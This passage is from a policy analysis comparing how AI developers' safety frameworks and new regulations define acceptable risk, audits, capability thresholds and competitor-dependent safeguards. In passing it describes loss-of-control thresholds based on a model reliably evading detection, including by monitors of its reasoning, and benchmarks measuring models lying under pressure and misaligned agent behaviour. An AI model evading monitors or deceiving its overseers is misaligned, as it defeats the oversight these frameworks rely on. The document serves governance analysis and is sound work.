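| Seoul commitments (2024) | Developer | Yes | Optional | None |
| SB 1047 as passed (2024, vetoed) | The law, as courts interpret "unreasonable risk" | Yes | Annual audit | Yes, mostly after actual or imminent harm |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developer | Only if its own framework says so | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |
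| White House Accord (2026) | Nobody | No limit to exceed | External auditor | None |

The accord's main addition is the external auditor. Google had opposed compulsory outside assessment under the EU Code, and Meta had refused to sign the Code. Both have now promised to use an external auditor, though nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The outside review is also narrower. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working. Suppose a company decides that its filter should stop 90% of dangerous requests, and the auditor finds that it stops 92%. The control works as the company intended, but the accord does not require the auditor to judge whether the remaining 8% makes the model too dangerous to release.

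Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from a requirement that auditors be accredited, but the question is fair. In financial auditing, outside bodies set the standards that auditors apply and can discipline those who do poor work. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, so the companies being audited may write much of the standards that auditors apply to them.

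Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex, which is in tension with a promise to hire outside auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

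Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead, Duball reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as "a start". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories did not agree to support such a law.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the White House published a timetable after its AI task force met the six companies. SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee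 that reviews compliance.

The six companies' minimum standards may differ, because they are internal and the timetable does not specify what they must contain. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check them against. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter and easier to test, but it would then be checking rules it had helped write, which threatens its independence.

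The timetable requires companies to announce their roadmaps, but only to have the standards "in place". If a large developer wrote those standards into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, it would have a legal duty to follow them, and the state could fine it if it didn't.

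## How do the companies decide that a risk is acceptable?

The EU Code and California's SB 53 both leave it to developers to set the limit on risk, so finding out what a company considers acceptable means reading its safety framework. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all published new or rewritten frameworks in the first half of 2026. These frameworks describe capability thresholds and testing in some detail, but most are vague about how low the remaining risk has to be.

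### OpenAI

OpenAI works under two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties, and is both its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

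OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches tier 2 for loss of control, for instance, if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release. The Code requires tiers for that risk, but the full version of the framework that the AI Office sees may include some.

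Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests it against scores set in advance to indicate that it may have reached a new tier. Users may later get more out of the model than the testers did, so OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also considers other evidence, such as attacks by expert testers and slower outside evaluations. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" about whether the model has reached the new tier.

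OpenAI then uses the evaluations to help judge whether a model's systemic risks "remain within acceptable levels" (section 2.3). It considers the scale and probability of the harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under section 2.5, it does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk". If the residual risk is within that level, with a safety margin, OpenAI may approve the model for further development, internal use and release.

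OpenAI does not define what level of risk is acceptable. Its framework has tiers, but it does not name a tier at which risk becomes unacceptable or list the safeguards each tier requires. If a model reached tier 2 for biological weapons and its filter stopped 95% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could find that sufficient or require 99.9%, and either decision would be consistent with its framework.

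The safety margin is more concrete. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It did so in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. This is caution about what a model can do, but the Code's margin must also allow for safeguards that fail, and OpenAI gives no example of allowing for that.

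OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "High" capability needs them before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice.

Under Section 2.5 of OpenAI's newer framework, safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised a risk once they bring it within acceptable levels, so the two tests are the same. The word "sufficiently" sets a threshold, where "minimise" alone would demand more. On this reading, neither test obliges OpenAI to keep reducing a risk below that level, whereas ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") would.

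OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the residual risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has oversight for EU purposes.

OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These thresholds, which follow SB 53, describe how severe an event must be for the framework to cover it. The American aviation rule also specifies the tolerated probability of an event, but OpenAI's definition sets no such limit. A model with a 1-in-10 chance of causing 60 deaths and a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance could both fall within the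 definition, which does not determine whether OpenAI may release either.

The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't set an acceptable probability of such harm either.

OpenAI may soon change its tests for acceptable risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before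 release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A safety case would force OpenAI to set out its reasoning, but the company would still have to state what level of risk it considers acceptable.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April. The framework defines two kinds of capability threshold. A "critical capability level" is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards. A "tracked capability level", new in this version, marks weaker abilities that could still cause significant harm. Section 1.3.5 sets a rule for each possible test result.

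| Result of the tests | When Google deems the risk acceptable | When the safeguards must pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached no threshold | Automatically | Not applicable |
| It has reached a threshold for misuse (CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation) | Safeguards have reduced the residual risk "to an acceptable level", and protection against theft is adequate | Before external deployment |
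| It has reached a critical level for automating AI research | The same two conditions | Before external or high-risk internal deployment |
| It has reached the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | The same two conditions, or theft protection is adequate and the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities | Before external or high-risk internal deployment |

A model's risk counts as acceptable if the model is below every threshold, because it should then lack the ability to contribute substantially to severe or significant harm. An outsider with the test results could apply this rule, although some thresholds require a lot of judgment. For instance, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

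Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers one, but Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable, it may respond by updating the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it can also shrink the safety margin between the alert threshold and the critical level after a model has already triggered the alert.

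Google's rule for models that have crossed a threshold is circular, because it deems the residual risk acceptable if safeguards have reduced that risk to an acceptable level. Google lists factors such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models can do. It does not explain how to weigh these factors or how much risk would be too much. A later passage narrows the test to how much a deployment increases the likelihood of harm, but Google must still reduce that increase to "an acceptable level".

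The evidence has to be stronger at higher thresholds. A model at a critical level needs a safety case, while a model at a tracked level needs only an assessment of its residual risk. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

A model at a critical level also needs protection against theft. Google can meet this condition by applying the security level it recommends for that threshold, by judging that another level is adequate, or by judging that the benefits of openly releasing the model's parameters outweigh the risks. If it chooses open release, it no longer has to meet any security standard.

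In a note below the rules, Google calls proportionality "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It is uncontroversial that bigger risks should have stronger safeguards, but the note also makes the cost of a safeguard part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In British nuclear regulation, by contrast, cost cannot excuse a plant that exceeds the upper limit.

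Google's recommended security levels show how it weighs risk against innovation. For a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends level 2+ on a scale based on RAND's. It considers anything higher, with "the resulting costs to innovation", probably unwarranted because society could adapt and defenders could use AI too. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level 4 despite the effect on innovation, though it stresses that the whole industry would have to do the same. A grave enough risk can therefore outweigh innovation, but Google does not state how much innovation a given reduction in risk is worth, so a reader could not predict what it would decide for a new kind of risk.

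The framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. The rules also apply to one threshold at a time, whereas the Code requires a signatory to judge the overall systemic risk as well. A model's risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation could each be barely acceptable, and section 1.3.5 has no rule for deciding whether the three together are acceptable.

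### Anthropic

Anthropic has changed its test for acceptable risk the most. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined the safeguards the company would need at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It kept this structure until version 2.2, of May 2025.

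In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company said the old policy had committed it to reducing its models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels" whatever its rivals did, and that it now thought pausing while they continued could make the world less safe. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

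The old test had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI itself. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. For the known-weapons threshold, it recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that using or stealing their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic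 harm.

That recommendation is close to a limit on risk, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It expects to meet them for known weapons and for misaligned systems, but does not guarantee it. For new weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security against well-resourced attackers, while its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more of the likely threats.

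Anthropic's decisions depend on a "risk-benefit determination". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then explains whether it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits", and why.

Suppose Anthropic estimates that a model carries a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of catastrophe, and the old kind of policy would have set the limit at 1 in 10,000. That policy would have required more safeguards or a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic may proceed if it thinks the model's benefits, such as faster medical research, are large enough. People who run AI companies tend to be optimistic about AI, and the more optimistic they are, the more risk they can accept under this test.

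Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant "in absolute terms", even if it decides to proceed. This gives its policy one advantage over those of OpenAI and Google, because readers can learn when the company has accepted a risk it considers significant.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the argument for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors. An outside review is required only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions.

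Anthropic gives no number for the risk it will tolerate. Its numbers instead define the automated-research threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a numerical safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it thought evaluation science was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

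Anthropic has updated the policy four times since the rewrite, but none of the updates restored the earlier commitment to an acceptable level of risk. In April 2026 it clarified that it may still pause in circumstances the policy does not cover, and gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new weapons. In July it specified that a model has not crossed the automated-research threshold if AI is only keeping progress steady as other sources of progress slow.

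Anthropic addresses its legal duties in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence, while the compliance frameworks cover the risks that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic, which include much smaller disasters. The distinction matters because California can enforce the framework that a company publishes under SB 53, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

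In Europe, Anthropic may proceed only if it determines that a model's systemic risks are acceptable, because it has signed the Code. It could try to argue that large benefits *make* a risk acceptable. The final text does not expressly prevent this, but the argument is harder to make because the drafters removed a provision that would have let developers continue on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis.

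### Meta

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has a more specific target for residual risk than most companies that signed it. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), Meta rates each model's risk before safeguards as critical, high, or "moderate or lower". A model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, such as a small group with little skill gaining enough scientific ability to do complex biological work. Meta may release such a model only if it has validated safeguards that "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model".

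Meta rates a model as moderate risk if the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, and it defines a substantial contribution as being "a material factor" in the outcome. That definition leaves room for argument, but at least people can argue about what the model would do in the world instead of guessing what Meta means by "acceptable".

The target is older than the current framework. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* was meant to keep the risk of catastrophe "within tolerable levels". If a model was high-risk, Meta would let only a research team use it and would add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate levels.

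Meta's update requires safeguards for more models but is more permissive about developing and releasing them. Previously, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario could not happen without it. Now a substantial contribution during development is enough. But the measure for critical models has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations", and the measure for high-risk models has changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the update "more rigorous", which is fair for the thresholds but not for the response to critical risk.

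Meta's rule for critical models is also hard to understand. A model can count as critical because it enables a threat scenario whose risk Meta cannot mitigate "in the proposed deployment context", yet Meta may deploy a critical model if it has sufficient mitigations. These provisions are consistent only if Meta changes the context, for example by offering the model through its own servers instead of publishing the parameters. Meta promises to do what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" to protect a critical model's parameters, so cost can limit the protection of its most dangerous models.

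Meta is the only one of the five companies whose current framework has numerical acceptance criteria. It offers them as illustrative examples and may revise them:

- **BioTIER**, which tests whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons: at least 80% refusals or safe responses, and at least 40% under a typical set of attacks on the safeguards.
- **MASK**, which tests whether a model lies under pressure: a score of at least 40%.
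- **Agent Misalignment**, which tests for misaligned behaviour: a score of at most 50%.

The BioTIER criterion applies to models above the moderate threshold. The other two apply once a model can, for example, usually complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more.

These limits are loose. Out of 100 dangerous requests, a model could give unsafe answers to 20 and still meet the BioTIER criterion, or to 60 if the user was attacking the safeguards. Whether such a model is a material factor in an attack depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose a plan requires five answers and each request succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker would get all five on the first try about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and more often with repeated tries. Meta also requires strong evidence that the safeguards are robust, so 80% and 40% are minimums. But it does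 not explain why a model with these scores would pose only a moderate risk.

Meta also uses a numerical threshold to decide whether a model needs further testing for cyberattack risk. It gives the model simple hacking challenges and measures "pass@10", the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. The threshold is cautious because a model with the same chance of success on every attempt needs only about a 13% chance each time to reach 75% over ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). Meta treats a model that reaches the threshold as high-risk until it has finished harder tests, such as having the model break into a realistic corporate network without setting off alarms.

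Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk rate a model's risk before safeguards. One passage of Meta's policy lets either of them approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta promises to publish its evidence and the reasons for its deployment decisions in a "preparedness report". It also considers a model's benefits and wants to deliver them while "maintaining an appropriate level of risk". Unlike Anthropic, it does not make its test for accepting a risk depend on those benefits.

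### xAI

xAI used to have the clearest numbers of all. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, had two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal benchmark, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK.

These limits were easy to understand, but they measured how often a model answered rather than the risk of an attack, which also depends on how many people ask and what they can do with the answers. A 1-in-20 answer rate also doesn't mean that a persistent user will fail 19 times out of 20. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tried 20 versions would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

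The limit on dishonesty, measured with the MASK benchmark, was weaker still. When an earlier version of the framework had the same limit, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". Even as a check on honesty, the limit would have allowed a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time. xAI also left room for exceptions because it thought the benefits of a deployment might sometimes outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark.

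xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither number. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, which is the Code's rule. In describing how it decides, it uses almost the same words as OpenAI had a month earlier. Both companies ask whether risks "remain within acceptable levels", consider "the scale and probability of harm", and make an overall judgment based on all the available evidence.

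xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its framework does not list any tiers. It may define them in a confidential version for the AI Office. It does not name the person who decides whether a risk is acceptable, although it assigns "risk owners" to monitor and mitigate particular risks.

xAI's new framework is better in some ways. It adds harmful manipulation to the risks xAI assesses and requires a safety margin. It also promises that xAI will proceed only if the risks are acceptable, which is firmer than the old promise to "balance various factors". But the old framework, unlike the new one, made a promise about a model's behaviour that was specific enough for xAI to have broken it.

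### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's 2025 framework combined a target like Meta's with a benefits test. Executives could approve a model's deployment on a recommendation that its safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that its marginal benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Because a model had to meet both conditions, large benefits could not excuse a high risk. Microsoft updated the framework in February 2026. It describes the updated version, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), as "flexible and durable" and expects to revise it significantly as the science of risk management develops.

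Amazon's 2025 framework, one of the twelve that METR compared, has critical thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model crosses one, Amazon will not deploy it until safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risk, for example by preventing users from reliably accessing the dangerous capability. Testers can check whether users have reliable access, but Amazon does not specify how reliable it must be for the safeguards to count as having failed.

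### Is "acceptable" independent of the decision to proceed?

| Company | Thresholds | Acceptance test | Who decides | Numerical acceptance limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control | "Within acceptable levels", with safety margins | Chief executive or a delegate | None |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked and critical capability levels | Below every level, or reduced "to an acceptable level" | "Appropriate governance function" | None |
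| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Benefits justify the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| Meta | Moderate or lower, high, critical | Risk no higher than a moderate model's | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Examples for BioTIER, MASK and Agent Misalignment |
| xAI | Tiers it does not list | "Within acceptable levels", with safety margins | Not named | None since June 2026 |

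If "acceptable" has a meaning separate from the company's decision to release a model, an outside expert with all the company's test results should be able to work out whether the risk was acceptable without knowing whether the model was released.

She could do this for a Google model below every threshold, and she could check a Meta model against the benchmark scores. She could also judge whether Meta was right that its safeguards had made the model no more dangerous than a moderate-risk one. For OpenAI, xAI, and Google models above a threshold, she would know which factors the company considered but not how much risk it allowed, so calling the risk acceptable amounts to deciding to proceed.

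It would be very hard to show that one of these companies had violated its framework by tolerating too much risk. The companies can still break their own rules, for example by skipping a test or releasing a model after finding its risk unacceptable. They also have to justify their findings to the AI Office, which can compare a company's justifications over time and ask why it accepted a risk it had previously rejected.

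Anthropic's expert, by contrast, could learn from a Risk Report that the company considered a risk high but had decided to proceed anyway. Anthropic assesses the risk separately from deciding whether to proceed, but the assessment does not constrain the decision much, because Anthropic also estimates the benefits.

The companies have a reasonable excuse for avoiding numbers. Google points out that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. xAI's old limits show that a precise number can be nearly irrelevant to the harm it is supposed to prevent. Still, even a rough limit on the probability of severe harm would tell outsiders more than a number like that, and OpenAI already has most of what it needs to set such a limit. It has defined severe harm, and it estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks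 and loss of control, but it has not published the probability it is prepared to accept.

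## Do safeguards depend on what competitors do?

A developer required to use state-of-the-art safeguards must keep up with its most careful competitor. But Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks also allow each company to decide that its own model needs less protection if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Anthropic has instead divided its policy into what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

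### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Google's and OpenAI's provisions rest on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

The last term is the baseline, and it rises whenever a competitor releases something dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before AI could help, the chance of a biological attack killing a million people was 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer has a model that would raise this to 10 in 10,000 if released without safeguards, so its marginal risk is 9 in 10,000. Then a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same ability and no effective safeguards, and the chance rises to 10 in 10,000. Releasing the developer's model without safeguards would now raise the chance only to 11 in 10,000, because most people who want this kind of help can already get it.

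The marginal risk has fallen from 9 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, even though the model is the same and the world is more dangerous. Measuring marginal risk makes sense because a filter on one company's model cannot stop anyone from using another's. But an annual 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths is still 100 expected deaths a year.

Some companies keep the baseline for their capability thresholds from rising by fixing it at a point in the past. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of tools available in 2021. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, used a baseline without generative AI. The model in the example would cross both companies' thresholds whether or not the rival's model existed.

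California's SB 53 makes a similar distinction. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model could reach the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it could not reach the threshold if a rival's model already made that scenario possible. Meta has since dropped that test.

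### Google DeepMind's two clauses

Once a model has crossed a threshold for misuse, Google has to decide whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It considers, among other things, what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. Google reasons that if those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", then "the marginal risk added by ...".

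The comparison with a rival's model is only one of the factors Google considers, so the clause does not automatically make the risk acceptable. But the clause attaches no conditions to the comparison. Google doesn't promise to announce that it has relied on a rival's model, to show that the rival's model is as capable, or to keep its own safeguards stronger.

Google does not list this factor for its thresholds on automated AI research and on stealth, which makes sense. Someone who wants help with a weapon can switch to another company's model, but if Google's own model sabotaged the company's research, weak safeguards at a competitor would not reduce the harm.

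The other clause covers protecting a model's parameters from theft and applies at every threshold. It allows Google to accept a level of security other than the one it recommends, for instance if its existing protections "match or exceed" those of comparable models.

If a model could fully automate Google's AI research and comparable models had only level 2 security, Google could use the clause to accept level 2 instead of the recommended level 4. The clause also doesn't specify which models count as comparable, so Google could compare its security with that of the best-protected similar model or the worst-protected one, which could be several levels apart.

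### OpenAI's provision and its conditions

Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework covers a competitor that releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI points out that this could raise the baseline risk and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

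- It has rigorously confirmed that the competitor's release happened as described.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to back this up.

The provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for a response. The provision is still stricter than Google's clauses, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements.

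OpenAI's promise to stay more protective is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI compares itself only with the careless competitor, not with the rest of the industry. If OpenAI's filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 20%, OpenAI could lower its own to 30% and still keep the promise. If the competitor released an open-weight model with no effective safeguards, almost any filter would be enough. The promise keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but if every company made it, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the worst developer's.

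The main limit on weakening safeguards therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk. In the example above, an unprotected release would add 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of an attack. If a filter reduces that in proportion to the requests it stops, a 99% filter leaves 0.01 in 10,000 and a 30% filter leaves 0.7. Switching from the 99% filter to the 30% filter would raise the total from 10.01 to 10.7 in 10,000. That is an increase of only about 7%, but it amounts to 69 more expected deaths a year. OpenAI does not define "meaningfully", so it is unclear whether this increase would count.

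OpenAI also has a less conspicuous way to take competitors into account. Under section 4.2, its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and that section includes none of the four conditions in section 4.3. The group could find a weak safeguard sufficient from the start because a competitor had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI might not regard this as an adjustment it had to announce. The wording equally supports the reading that section 4.3's conditions apply, because that section deals with this situation specifically.

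OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework on 1 September 2026, when it classified Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model with Critical cyber capability. The company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the provision on competitors may change.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Google and OpenAI relax their requirements in response to a competitor's actions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2026 does not depend on any particular release. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone.

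The gap is widest for help with inventing new biological or chemical weapons, where Anthropic's own security plans fall short of what it recommends for everyone.

Regardless of what its competitors do, Anthropic promises mainly to explain itself in its regular Risk Reports. Outsiders can therefore compare the safeguards Anthropic considers necessary with the ones it has, which is harder with Google or OpenAI. But Anthropic can go without the missing safeguards for as long as the rest of the industry does.

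Anthropic can also consider competitors' models when deciding whether to proceed, but its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any argument that depends heavily on those models. Google's published rules for accepting a risk include no comparable check on its use of marginal risk.

### One model under each rule

In the earlier example, a developer's model can help novices make a known biological weapon. The table shows what could change under each set of rules if a rival publishes an unprotected open-weight model with the same ability.

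| Rule | Does the model still cross the threshold? | What could the rival's model change? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, on a baseline without generative AI | Google may count the added risk as low and accept weaker safeguards |
| OpenAI | Yes, on a 2021 baseline | OpenAI may lower its requirements if it meets the four conditions |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the threshold depends only on what the model can do | The rival's model can support the argument for proceeding |
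| Meta, 2025 | Not the critical threshold | The new model no longer "uniquely" enables the attack |
| Meta, 2026 | Only if the model is still "a material factor" | If it is not, Meta could rate the model as moderate risk |
| EU Code | Depends on the developer's own tiers | The developer may try to justify counting only the added risk |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | No capability threshold | Each safeguard prevents less harm, so the duty requires fewer of them |
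| State-of-the-art duty | No capability threshold | Nothing, since the best known safeguards are the same |

Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons also becomes easier to meet, because it concerns whether a model makes catastrophic harm significantly *more* likely. If the comparison is with a world that already contains the rival's model, a developer with weaker safeguards can still argue that its own model does not.

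ALARP is on the list because it compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. Suppose the attack would cost $10 trillion, and a filter that removes 99% of the model's added risk costs $3 billion a year. Before the rival's release, the filter would prevent about $8.9 billion a year in expected losses, so even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require it. After the release, it would prevent only about $1 billion a year, a third of its cost. The developer could then decline the filter under a disproportion factor of 2, but not under a factor of 10. A duty to keep reducing risk therefore doesn't protect against falling standards unless someone also sets a fixed baseline.

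### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code also allows comparisons between models, but its method differs from Google's. Under Appendix 2, a company may treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" on a systemic risk if the model compares well with a safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have passed the Code's full assessment with its risks found acceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to believe that that model's risks are unacceptable.

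The new model must then create no materially different way for the harm to happen and score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

Although an open-weight rival passes part of this test more easily than a closed one, because anyone can examine its parameters, the rival in the example cannot be the reference model. It helps novices make biological weapons and has no effective safeguards, which is a reasonable ground to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Appendix 2 applies only when the other model is safe, unlike Google's clause, which applies when the other model is poorly protected.

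The exemptions are also limited. A company with a similarly safe model does not have to use independent outside evaluators before release or give outsiders the testing access that the Code otherwise requires afterwards. It can also skip some reports and public summaries. But it still has to analyse the risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and put appropriate safeguards in place.

A signatory might also take competitors into account by writing marginal risk into its own acceptance criteria. Samwald and colleagues list the capabilities of other models on the market among the information a developer might gather when analysing a risk. A signatory using such criteria would have to persuade the AI Office that counting only the risk its model adds ensures that the risk is acceptable, which would be difficult if the total were already very high.

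One provision of the Code explicitly depends on competitors. It exempts models from the security commitment if they are less capable than an open-weight model, because a thief would gain little by stealing them. The model in the example equals its rival in one dangerous ability, which is not enough to show that it is less capable.

A competitor's failure can also oblige a signatory to reassess its framework. Under Measure 1.3, this can happen when a serious incident involving a similar model is likely to indicate that the risks of the signatory's own model are unacceptable. For example, if criminals got past a rival's filter, a company with a similar filter might have to check its own.

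### The argument for matching competitors

The companies have given several reasons for making safeguards depend on one another. Together they form this argument:

1. Some safeguards protect society only if every developer with comparable models uses them.
2. No developer can make its competitors use them.
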